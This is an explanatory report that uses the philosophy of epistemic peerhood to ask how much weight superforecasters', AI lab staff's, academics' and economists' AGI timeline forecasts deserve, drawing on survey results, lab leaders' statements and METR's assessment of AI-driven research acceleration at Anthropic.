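# Are superforecasters, AI lab staff, academics and economists epistemic peers on AGI timelines?

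## What makes two forecasters epistemic peers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most human intellectual work about as well as people can. Researchers have proposed many definitions, and nobody knows when a system will first meet any given one. Four groups are prominent among those who forecast the date: superforecasters, who earned that title through accuracy in forecasting tournaments; staff at the companies that build the most capable AI models; academic AI researchers; and economists. An outsider who hears different dates from them has to decide how seriously to take each group's forecasts.

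Philosophers call people epistemic peers on a question if their evidence about it is equally good and they are equally competent at reasoning from it. Chen and Worsnip describe conciliatory views in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, on which peers who find that they disagree should move towards each other's opinions, sometimes as far as suspending judgement. On steadfast views, peers need not do this. Kelly (2006) defended a steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, arguing that someone who has scrutinized the evidence thoroughly may keep their belief even though a peer strongly disagrees.

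### Definitions of peerhood

The term "epistemic peer" goes back to Gary Gutting, who in 1982 applied it to people alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues". These are all qualities of mind. The list leaves out what a person has read or seen, so two equally sharp and honest detectives would be peers under Gutting's definition even if only one had visited the crime scene.

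Kelly counts two people as epistemic peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it (evidential parity) and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias (cognitive parity). Having the same evidence isn't enough for equal familiarity, since someone who skimmed a file knows it less well than a colleague who studied it for a week. Kelly also ties the virtues to a subject matter, because a person can be objective about most things but badly biased about the quality of their own work. This matters a good deal here because superforecasters proved their skill on subjects such as elections and wars, while AI lab staff are forecasting the success of their own employers.

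Much of the later discussion centers on an example from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends at dinner agree to add a 20% tip to the bill and split it evenly. Two of them, called Ana and Ben here, work out the shares in their heads. Ana gets $43 each and Ben gets $45. They have eaten out together for years, and when their answers have differed, each has been right equally often. Both can see the total, neither is unusually tired, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen concludes that Ana should give the two figures roughly equal credence, because she has no reason to think the mistake is Ben's rather than hers.

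Either condition can fail while the other holds. Suppose the waiter wrote a late round of drinks on the back of the bill and only Ben turned it over. Ana's arithmetic is as good as ever, but her total leaves out those drinks, so only evidential parity fails. If instead they both see the full bill but Ana has drunk most of the wine, their evidence is equal but cognitive parity fails. Bias can also break cognitive parity. If Ana is short of cash, and tends to underestimate what everyone owes when she is, Ben has reason to trust his sum over hers even when she is sober.

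King (2012) argues in *Disagreement* that people rarely meet a standard of strict equality, but Christensen does not require it. Two pollsters who question different but comparable samples have different evidence of the same quality, and he treats their disagreement much as he treats the diners'. If one sample was slightly smaller, that pollster's opinion still deserves substantial weight, and so does the answer of a friend who is slightly worse at calculation. Kelly points out that "equal" can itself be read more or less strictly. Two people can be the same height by everyday standards but not by a stricter measure, and whether two people are peers likewise depends on how large a difference has to be before it counts. Only this looser reading is workable for comparing whole groups, since a typical superforecaster and a typical economist are unlikely to have read the same papers. On this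 reading, they are peers unless the gap between them is big enough to favour one.

Adam Elga, also writing in 2007, defined peerhood by likelihood of error instead of by a list of qualities. As Simpson (2013) reports the test in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Ana should regard Ben as a peer if she thinks that, should they disagree, they are equally likely to be mistaken. Two people can pass this test and fail Kelly's conditions, or the reverse. A tipsy Ben who saw the back of the bill and a sober Ana who did not might be wrong equally often, in which case they pass Elga's test but fail both of Kelly's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) also allows a strength in one respect to offset a weakness in another, such as background knowledge or time spent on the question. In the opposite case, Ana and Ben have the same bill and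 seem alike in every virtue, but a notebook of past dinners shows that Ben was right in four out of five of their disagreements. They then seem to meet Kelly's conditions but fail Elga's test. Ana may not know what explains the record, but it is hard to see why she should ignore it.

The words "should they disagree" are essential to the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who is confident that global warming is happening and thinks his acquaintance Taylor is as likely as he is to judge the matter correctly, largely because he expects her to agree with him. If he supposes that she denies it, he thinks there is an over 95% chance that she is the one in error. The same entry describes two mathematics students who compare homework answers. When their answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong the other 20%, so a new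 disagreement gives no reason to favour either student. Many people may treat rival AGI forecasters as the man treats Taylor, respecting their judgement until they learn that they disagree about the date.

Simpson sees a danger of dogmatism in this. Ana can check Ben's past arithmetic against something other than her own opinions. But in a dispute over socialised healthcare, each side's evidence about the other's judgement consists largely of the other's views on neighbouring political questions, which it will also think are wrong. Each side therefore rates the other's judgement lower and keeps its own view. The same can happen in disputes over AGI, because beliefs about dates tend to go with beliefs about whether larger models will keep improving and whether test scores measure anything useful. Someone who holds all of these beliefs will think that the people who doubt them have been wrong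 on every point.

Christensen's remedy is a rule of independence, which requires us to judge who is more likely to have erred without relying on the reasoning under dispute. Ana may not argue that Ben is wrong because the answer is $43. She may, however, dismiss him if he announces $450, which is more than the whole bill, because she then has evidence that he skipped a common-sense check far more reliable than mental arithmetic. Steadfast philosophers resist the rule, and Kelly has asked why a peer's misreading of the evidence should not itself count as a reason to favor one's own answer. Whether or not that objection works for Ana, an outsider comparing four groups has no answer of their own to defend, so they lose little by accepting the rule. Under it, they may demote a group for poor data or a bad record, but not merely for giving an early or late date.

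*What should we do when we disagree?* (Lackey 2005) adds full disclosure to the conditions for being peers. Its example is two colleagues who have argued about the existence of God for ten years. They are evidential and cognitive equals, and they have told each other all their reasons and arguments. In the restaurant case, Ana and Ben can have the same bill and the same skill but fail to meet the disclosure condition, because each announces a figure without showing any working. If Ben had explained his sum, one of them might have noticed that he added the tip twice. According to Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Lackey sets a lower standard for ordinary disputes, requiring only that the parties would have considered each other rough equals beforehand, and she warns that demanding equality in everything would turn peers into "epistemic clones". Disclosure still matters in the AGI debate,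 because confidentiality keeps some well-informed forecasters from giving all their reasons.

### Timelines, calibration and time horizons

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI first meets a stated definition of general intelligence. F(t) is the probability a forecaster assigns to AGI having arrived by the end of year t. F can't fall as t increases, and it may stay below 100% if the forecaster thinks AGI might never come. When people quote a single year, they usually mean the median, the year in which F reaches 50%.

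Two forecasters can give the same median date for AGI and still disagree about its timing. Suppose one puts the chance of AGI at 35% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 60% by 2060, while another says 5%, 50% and 95% for the same years. Both have a median of 2035, but they disagree sharply about the next few years and about the long run. On the broad usage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any difference in confidence about a claim is a disagreement, so these two disagree about "AGI by 2030" and agree about "AGI by 2035". Since peerhood is relative to a question, they could be peers on one of those claims and not on the other.

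Neither outcome would refute a forecast of 35%, but an assessor can score a long run of forecasts. One thing to look for is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If 30 of 100 days are wet, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Another who says "75%" on 40 days, including all 30 wet ones, and "0%" on the other 60 is also perfectly calibrated, and much more informative.

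The Brier score, which Christensen mentions as a way of comparing two meteorologists, measures the difference. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says "30%" scores 0.21 and the other scores 0.075. Such scores also offer a sensible way to apply Elga's test to opinions stated as probabilities. Two forecasters pass if, given that their timelines differ, each is equally likely to score better. However, AGI will arrive for the first time at most once under any given definition. Nobody can build a calibration record on that event, so evidence about a forecaster's skill has to come from other questions.

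Some of the evidence on AGI is public, including models' time horizons, which this report will refer to again. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may spend only minutes on each. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

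To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster has to judge whether the trend will continue. They also have to decide what length of task, what kinds of work and what success rate would amount to general intelligence. Two people can therefore have evidential parity on the graph and still reach dates many years apart.

### The four groups

Non-experts have to identify experts by indirect signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists five that the philosopher Alvin Goldman explored: the arguments the contenders make, agreement from other apparent experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The four groups owe their standing to different signs.

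Superforecasters earn the title through their track record. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year the team gave the title to roughly the top 2% of its forecasters. The questions were mostly geopolitical and mostly resolved within about a year, so the title is good evidence of how well superforecasters reason about questions of that type, but not of how much they know about AI.

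Lab staff belong to their group because of where they work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind generally hire people to build, study and sell models, and rarely for their calibration. These employees differ from the other groups in having some access to unpublished results, though a researcher who monitors a training run has far more than a recruiter who hears about it from colleagues. Many also have a financial or reputational stake in the technology, which could bias their forecasts.

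Survey organisers commonly select academic AI researchers on a different basis, by inviting people who have published at the main machine-learning conferences. Reviewers have vouched for those people's technical work, but nobody in the process checks whether they can forecast. Economists also qualify by credentials, usually a doctorate together with a university post or a publication record. They specialise in economic growth and in diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and the wider economy after it becomes technically possible. Some economists study AI closely, but many have never trained a model.

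The groups overlap. Yann LeCun spent more than a decade as a senior AI scientist at Meta while holding a chair at New York University. Ronnie Chatterji, a professor at Duke University's business school, became OpenAI's chief economist in 2024. Academics who move to industry keep their training and gain new evidence, so a person can change groups without any change in reasoning ability. Tournament organisers have also recruited AI specialists, some of whom may forecast well, to take part alongside superforecasters. A survey of conference authors will include company employees as well as professors, so unless the organisers separate the two, some lab staff will be on both sides of a comparison between "researchers" and lab staff.

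Philosophers defined epistemic peerhood for two people considering one question. Applied to groups, the term compares their typical members. Two groups are peers if someone who knew only which group each forecaster came from would have no good reason to expect better evidence or reasoning from either. This can be true of the groups even if many pairs of individuals from them are not peers. An economist who has spent years measuring what AI models do in workplaces may well know more about the models' abilities than a tax lawyer at an AI lab, and an academic with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments has shown a skill that most colleagues have never tested. Such facts about a person, when available, should usually count for more than the group label.

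An outsider may have little evidence about how two groups of forecasters compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with body weight. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but an onlooker often can't tell which is heavier, and might as well treat them as equal when making a decision that depends on weight. Disagreement with someone of unknown standing plausibly works the same way. If so, an outsider can treat two groups of forecasters as peers without proof that they are equal, as long as there is no good reason to rank one above the other.

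## What each group forecasts, and whether they answer the same question

In the restaurant, $43 and $45 conflict because Ana and Ben both calculated an equal share with a 20% tip. If Ana had assumed a 15% tip, both figures could be right, and neither friend would have reason to doubt the other's arithmetic. AGI forecasts can differ for the same reason. Forecasters use "AGI" for milestones of very different difficulty, and some give a date only on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also forecast at different times, and those who answered a year ago had less evidence. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore disappear if they answer the same question at about the same time.

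### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has asked several of these groups the same questions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month because little earlier work had mapped what they believe about AI's future. The experts are computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists.

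When the panel launched, 41 of its 76 computer scientists and 54 of its 68 economists were professors. Another 76 experts worked in industry, but only 20 of them worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. The panel is therefore useful for comparing superforecasters, academics and economists, but we can learn little from it about what lab staff think.

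The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happens at all. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, by the standards of 2025. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

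That is a demanding milestone. A model that beat nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer would not meet it if it was mediocre at air traffic control. Nor would one that a lab kept for internal use, or one that cost $300 an hour to do a job that people do for $50. The majority condition can make forecasts later still, because panellists are forecasting when a majority will agree that the milestone has been met. Someone who expects such a system in 2040, but thinks most colleagues won't accept it until 2045, should answer 2045.

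A footnote to the same post describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. The longer definition is safer to use because the institute presents its results next to it.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

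### From a conditional median to a timeline

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" looks like a fair summary of these answers, but it overstates them. The year 2050 is a conditional median. It divides in half only those futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't. To get the unconditional timeline, F(t), multiply the two answers:

F(t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t, given AGI before 2100)

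This multiplication gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and 60% by 2065. A forecaster with these opinions thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by 2050.

The experts' unconditional probability, F, reaches 50% when their conditional probability reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between their 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. If the conditional probability rises steadily between those years, their unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the multiplication gives an unconditional probability of 40% by 2047. If their conditional probability rises after the median at the same rate as the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054 or 2055.

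All of these are rough figures, because the panellist with the median probability need not be the one with the median year. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Conditional median | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 2050 | 45% |
| Second | 80% | 2070 | 20% |
| Third | 30% | 2040 | 21% |

The second panellist expects AGI to come late, while the third doubts that it will come but thinks that if it does, it will be soon. The median probability that AGI ever comes is 80%, and the median year if it does is 2050. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by the median year gives 40%, yet the median of the three panellists' own probabilities for 2050 is only 21%. The real panel is much larger and the gap may be smaller, but the only way to be sure is to multiply each person's own answers before taking a median. Until someone does that, 40%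 by 2050 is an estimate, though it is still better than treating 2050 as an ordinary median, which ignores the 20% chance that AGI never comes.

### Differences between groups and within them

The three-year gap between experts and superforecasters is small compared with the uncertainty forecasters report. For the experts, 26 years separate the date with a 25% chance from the date with a 75% chance. This range reflects a typical expert's uncertainty, but experts also disagree widely with each other. In the panel's early waves, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave about an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while the most sceptical quarter gave about 30%. Knowing only that a forecaster is an expert or a superforecaster therefore doesn't help much in guessing what they will predict.

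Experts' forecasts also seem to differ little by field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a summary of the first three waves, reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But some of the groups had around 70 people, so a modest difference would be hard to detect. The finding also covers many questions about AI progress at once, and the highlights of the eighth wave give a single AGI date for all four fields combined. Most of the industry respondents worked outside the leading companies, so their agreement with professors is weak evidence about lab staff.

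The panel shows that an outsider has less disagreement to resolve among academics, economists and superforecasters than their reputations might suggest. But matching forecasts don't make people peers. If Ana and Ben had both said $43, that would not show that they were equally good at arithmetic.

In 2025 the institute also found few differences between experts and superforecasters, and where they did differ, the experts tended to expect more progress. By the eighth wave, the superforecasters forecast a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts did, and faster progress on a near-term question about time horizons. In both the first and eighth waves, the institute asked panellists where AI would stand in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans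 at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 in about nine months, and the superforecasters' answer moved by more than the original gap. Comparing the superforecasters' 2025 answer with the experts' 2026 answer would give a gap of 0.56, more than three times the actual 2026 gap.

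The difference was bigger in a tournament that the institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave a median 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, while experts gave 45.5%. Only 12 to 15 experts answered, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts by five kinds of expert in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, so it would be a mistake to quote the 20.5% as the superforecasters' current view.

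The panel's early results mix up two questions. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one as the best match at the end of that year. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A second critique, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes between the probability of rapid progress, a forecast of how the panel will vote, and the share of panellists who will choose "rapid".

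An answer of 30% can mean different things. One forecaster might think there is a 30% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that every panellist chooses "rapid", and a 70% chance that none will. The expected share of votes for "rapid" and the probability that it wins a majority are then both 30%. Another forecaster might be certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate". That forecaster also answers 30%, but sees no chance of a majority for "rapid".

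The institute agreed to correct its wording so that each figure would refer to the scenario that best matches events, rather than to the scenario itself. The figures would still be shares of votes, not probabilities. For the eighth wave's AGI question, however, the institute asked for the probability of a majority, so the 80% is a probability, though of a vote's outcome.

### Dates from lab leaders

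Lab leaders mostly give their dates in interviews, where they can choose the milestone. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, compares this with his earlier statements. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, with computing power as the biggest bottleneck. Two months later he said three to five years, give or take one. He based the latest estimate partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company he also runs.

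According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala describes the same forecast as one of human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A system could easily meet the second standard years before the first. Neither version includes a price limit, a commercial release or a vote, so a system that met either one could exist inside Google DeepMind for some time before it met the panel's definition.

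A comparable forecast is harder to find at OpenAI. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model qualified as AGI, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes more guarded remarks. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

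Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI a poorly defined term and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). Three days after the launch, *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reported that OpenAI executives said they were 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal system by the end of the year.

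These people run the same company and presumably see much the same unpublished results, so it is unlikely that one of them knows of a breakthrough the others have missed. More likely, they mean different things by AGI, or doubt that the term has a definite meaning. An outsider who compared "AGI is here" with the panel's 2050 would therefore learn almost nothing about whether OpenAI's leaders and economists disagree over what AI can do.

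Hassabis's forecast at least has a date that can turn out wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups against 18 months of AI progress and judged company leaders slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, what they expected in six months took six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years also took one to three times as long, AGI in his sense would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035, though Todd's rule comes from a much shorter horizon.

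Chief executives speak to an audience that includes investors and recruits, so their public statements may not match what most of their employees believe. Anthropic surveyed its own staff about Nobel-level discoveries, so the results do not settle whether employees share their leaders' views on AGI.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives some of the earliest dates for precisely defined milestones. Its members don't fit neatly into any of the four groups, but people often use their forecasts as a proxy for the views of AI lab staff.

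Their first milestone is the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that such a system must do all the coding and match a top human team at choosing research directions, designing experiments and interpreting results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the three, only TED-AI resembles what most people mean by AGI, and the project labels it AGI in its own charts.

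In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

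The biggest reason was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had studied Anthropic's internal data. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to imply that AI progress is already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even their most aggressive model had predicted less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

They also used several methods to estimate from the new evidence when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending lab employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The same few people produced all these estimates from overlapping evidence, but the results span more than a year.

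Their November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had decided to assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, after finding that they had not been clear about this, even among themselves. The panel's question has no such condition, so its members should allow for regulation, war and other causes of delay. For example, suppose someone gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down, and also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule that out. Their unconditional probability is 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%.

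### Which gaps remain

The table sets out what happens to some commonly quoted gaps after these adjustments.

| Comparison | Dates as quoted | After aligning milestone, condition and survey date | Does a gap remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts and superforecasters | 2050 and 2047 | Same question in the same weeks | Three years, small beside each side's uncertainty |
| Computer scientists, economists, industry and policy experts on the panel | One pooled AGI date | Same questions about AI progress in 2025 | No systematic gap found |
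| Hassabis and panel experts | 2028–2029 and 2050 | In April 2026, very likely by 2031 against about 20% by 2039; milestones only partly alike | Yes, a large one |
| AI Futures Project and panel experts | 2027 and 2050 | Perhaps 18–33% by the end of 2032 against about 20% by 2039; survey dates six months apart | Yes, but well under 23 years |
| Brockman and panel experts | Already here and 2050 | No common milestone | Impossible to tell |

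Hassabis's April interview is the best one to compare with the panel's forecasts, because the panel's eighth wave began that month. The different definitions of AGI explain some of the gap between the forecasts. But even if a system with all human cognitive abilities took another five years to become cheap, go on sale and convince most of the panel, he would still expect AGI by about 2036. The median expert gave AGI less than a 20% chance of arriving by then.

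The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the comparison has to start from the project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. If there is an even chance of a slowdown that delays TED-AI beyond that date, the range halves to about 18–33%. Allowing another five years for the price limit, commercial release and the panel's vote moves those probabilities from the end of 2027 to the end of 2032. The median expert's timeline reaches the same probabilities between shortly before 2039 and about 2046. On these assumptions, the remaining gap is six to fourteen years. The chance of a slowdown and the five-year allowance are both guesses, and the gap is bigger if a slowdown is unlikely.

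The six months between the two surveys are harder to allow for, since panellists in May could not have known what METR would report in November, but we can compare earlier forecasts instead. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of 2035 for TED-AI, which he had moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. The panel's unconditional median a few months later was in the late 2050s. The forecasts were therefore about two decades apart before the METR report, although some of that gap comes from the milestone and from the project's unclear condition at the time.

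Lifland's revisions are a reason not to treat any of these dates as settled. Within ten months, he went from a median of 2035 to giving at least a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028. If the panel answered again today, its dates might well be earlier too.

The groups still disagree, but much more about the next decade or so than about the century as a whole. Their probabilities of AGI in the 2030s are far apart. The median expert and the median superforecaster both give AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and a lab leader who expects it by 2029 would also think it likely this century.

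## What lab staff know that outsiders do not

The forecasts still conflict mostly about the next decade or so, and recent lab results should matter more for those years than for later ones. Lab staff may be like Ben when he alone turned over the restaurant bill and saw the extra drinks. If so, evidential parity fails, and an outsider has some reason to lean towards the lab staff's dates even if they reason no better than anyone else.

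Outsiders can rarely find out how much unpublished evidence lab staff have. In 2026, however, Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks, which makes it possible to estimate how much such evidence matters.

### What labs keep to themselves

Labs have at least four kinds of unpublished evidence that bear on when AGI will arrive: the scores of unreleased models, training results and compute, data on how staff use AI, and research plans.

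Labs test models before selling them, and some models never go on sale. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's assessment dated models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees, so even unreleased models appear on the timeline. Their scores show how far AI has already got. If a lab's best model is four months ahead of anything on sale, an outsider who extends the public trend will predict a date four months too late, whether that date is in 2028 or 2050.

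Training results and compute (the amount of computation a lab uses) are a better guide to where the trend is going. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied. The list includes Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform, along with measures of pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and of reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scored attempts at tasks. If early results from a training run fall short of such a forecast, staff can lengthen their AGI timelines months before outsiders hear of a disappointing model.

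Anthropic has chosen to publish some of its usage data on how much AI already helps to build AI. According to *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The same article describes a test of research judgement that has more bearing on AGI. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In every case the human's choice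 left room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the staff. The rise is informative even so, because choosing what to try next is a part of research that people at the company still do better.

When a lab publishes a figure, its staff can still know more than readers about how it was produced. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a true fourfold gain would call for radically shorter timelines, but it asks how Anthropic worded the question and how long people spent answering, both of which the employees who took part know. METR (2026) similarly thought an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size,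 its coarse questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Of the things lab staff know about, research plans extend furthest into the future. A team may have a method that works in small experiments and that the company hopes to use in the model after next. These plans are also the least reliable evidence, because a method that works on a small model can work less well than hoped on a large one.

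The four kinds differ in how soon outsiders learn of them and how many employees see them. Labs don't publish who can open which files, so the last column below is an estimate.

| Evidence | When outsiders learn of it | Who sees it inside |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | Usually at release, weeks or months later, and perhaps never if the lab shelves the model | Most staff may be able to use the model, but fewer see the full results |
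| Training results and compute | Seldom, and mostly in summary | Probably a minority who train models, and senior managers |
| Usage and productivity data | When the company decides to publish a figure | Everyone knows their own experience, but few see company-wide data |
| Research plans | When a paper or a finished model reveals them, if ever | Each team knows its own, and a few leaders know most of them |

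A typical lab employee therefore has a modest advantage, mainly from having used a better model than the public has. Few people have all four kinds of evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

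The access was generous but incomplete. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny adds that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Most of the team agreed with this estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

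The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed this index to combine results from many tests into a single score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave figures from 2.9 down to 1.1, which would leave hardly any speed-up to explain, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

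The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the pooled trend a poor guide to Anthropic.

These weaknesses are less damaging because METR's evidence for a doubling also included material that it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks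 and forecasts. These are mostly training results and research plans, the evidence that the fewest employees see.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is helping, since a company could also hire more people or buy more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. Both Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, present this share as tentative.

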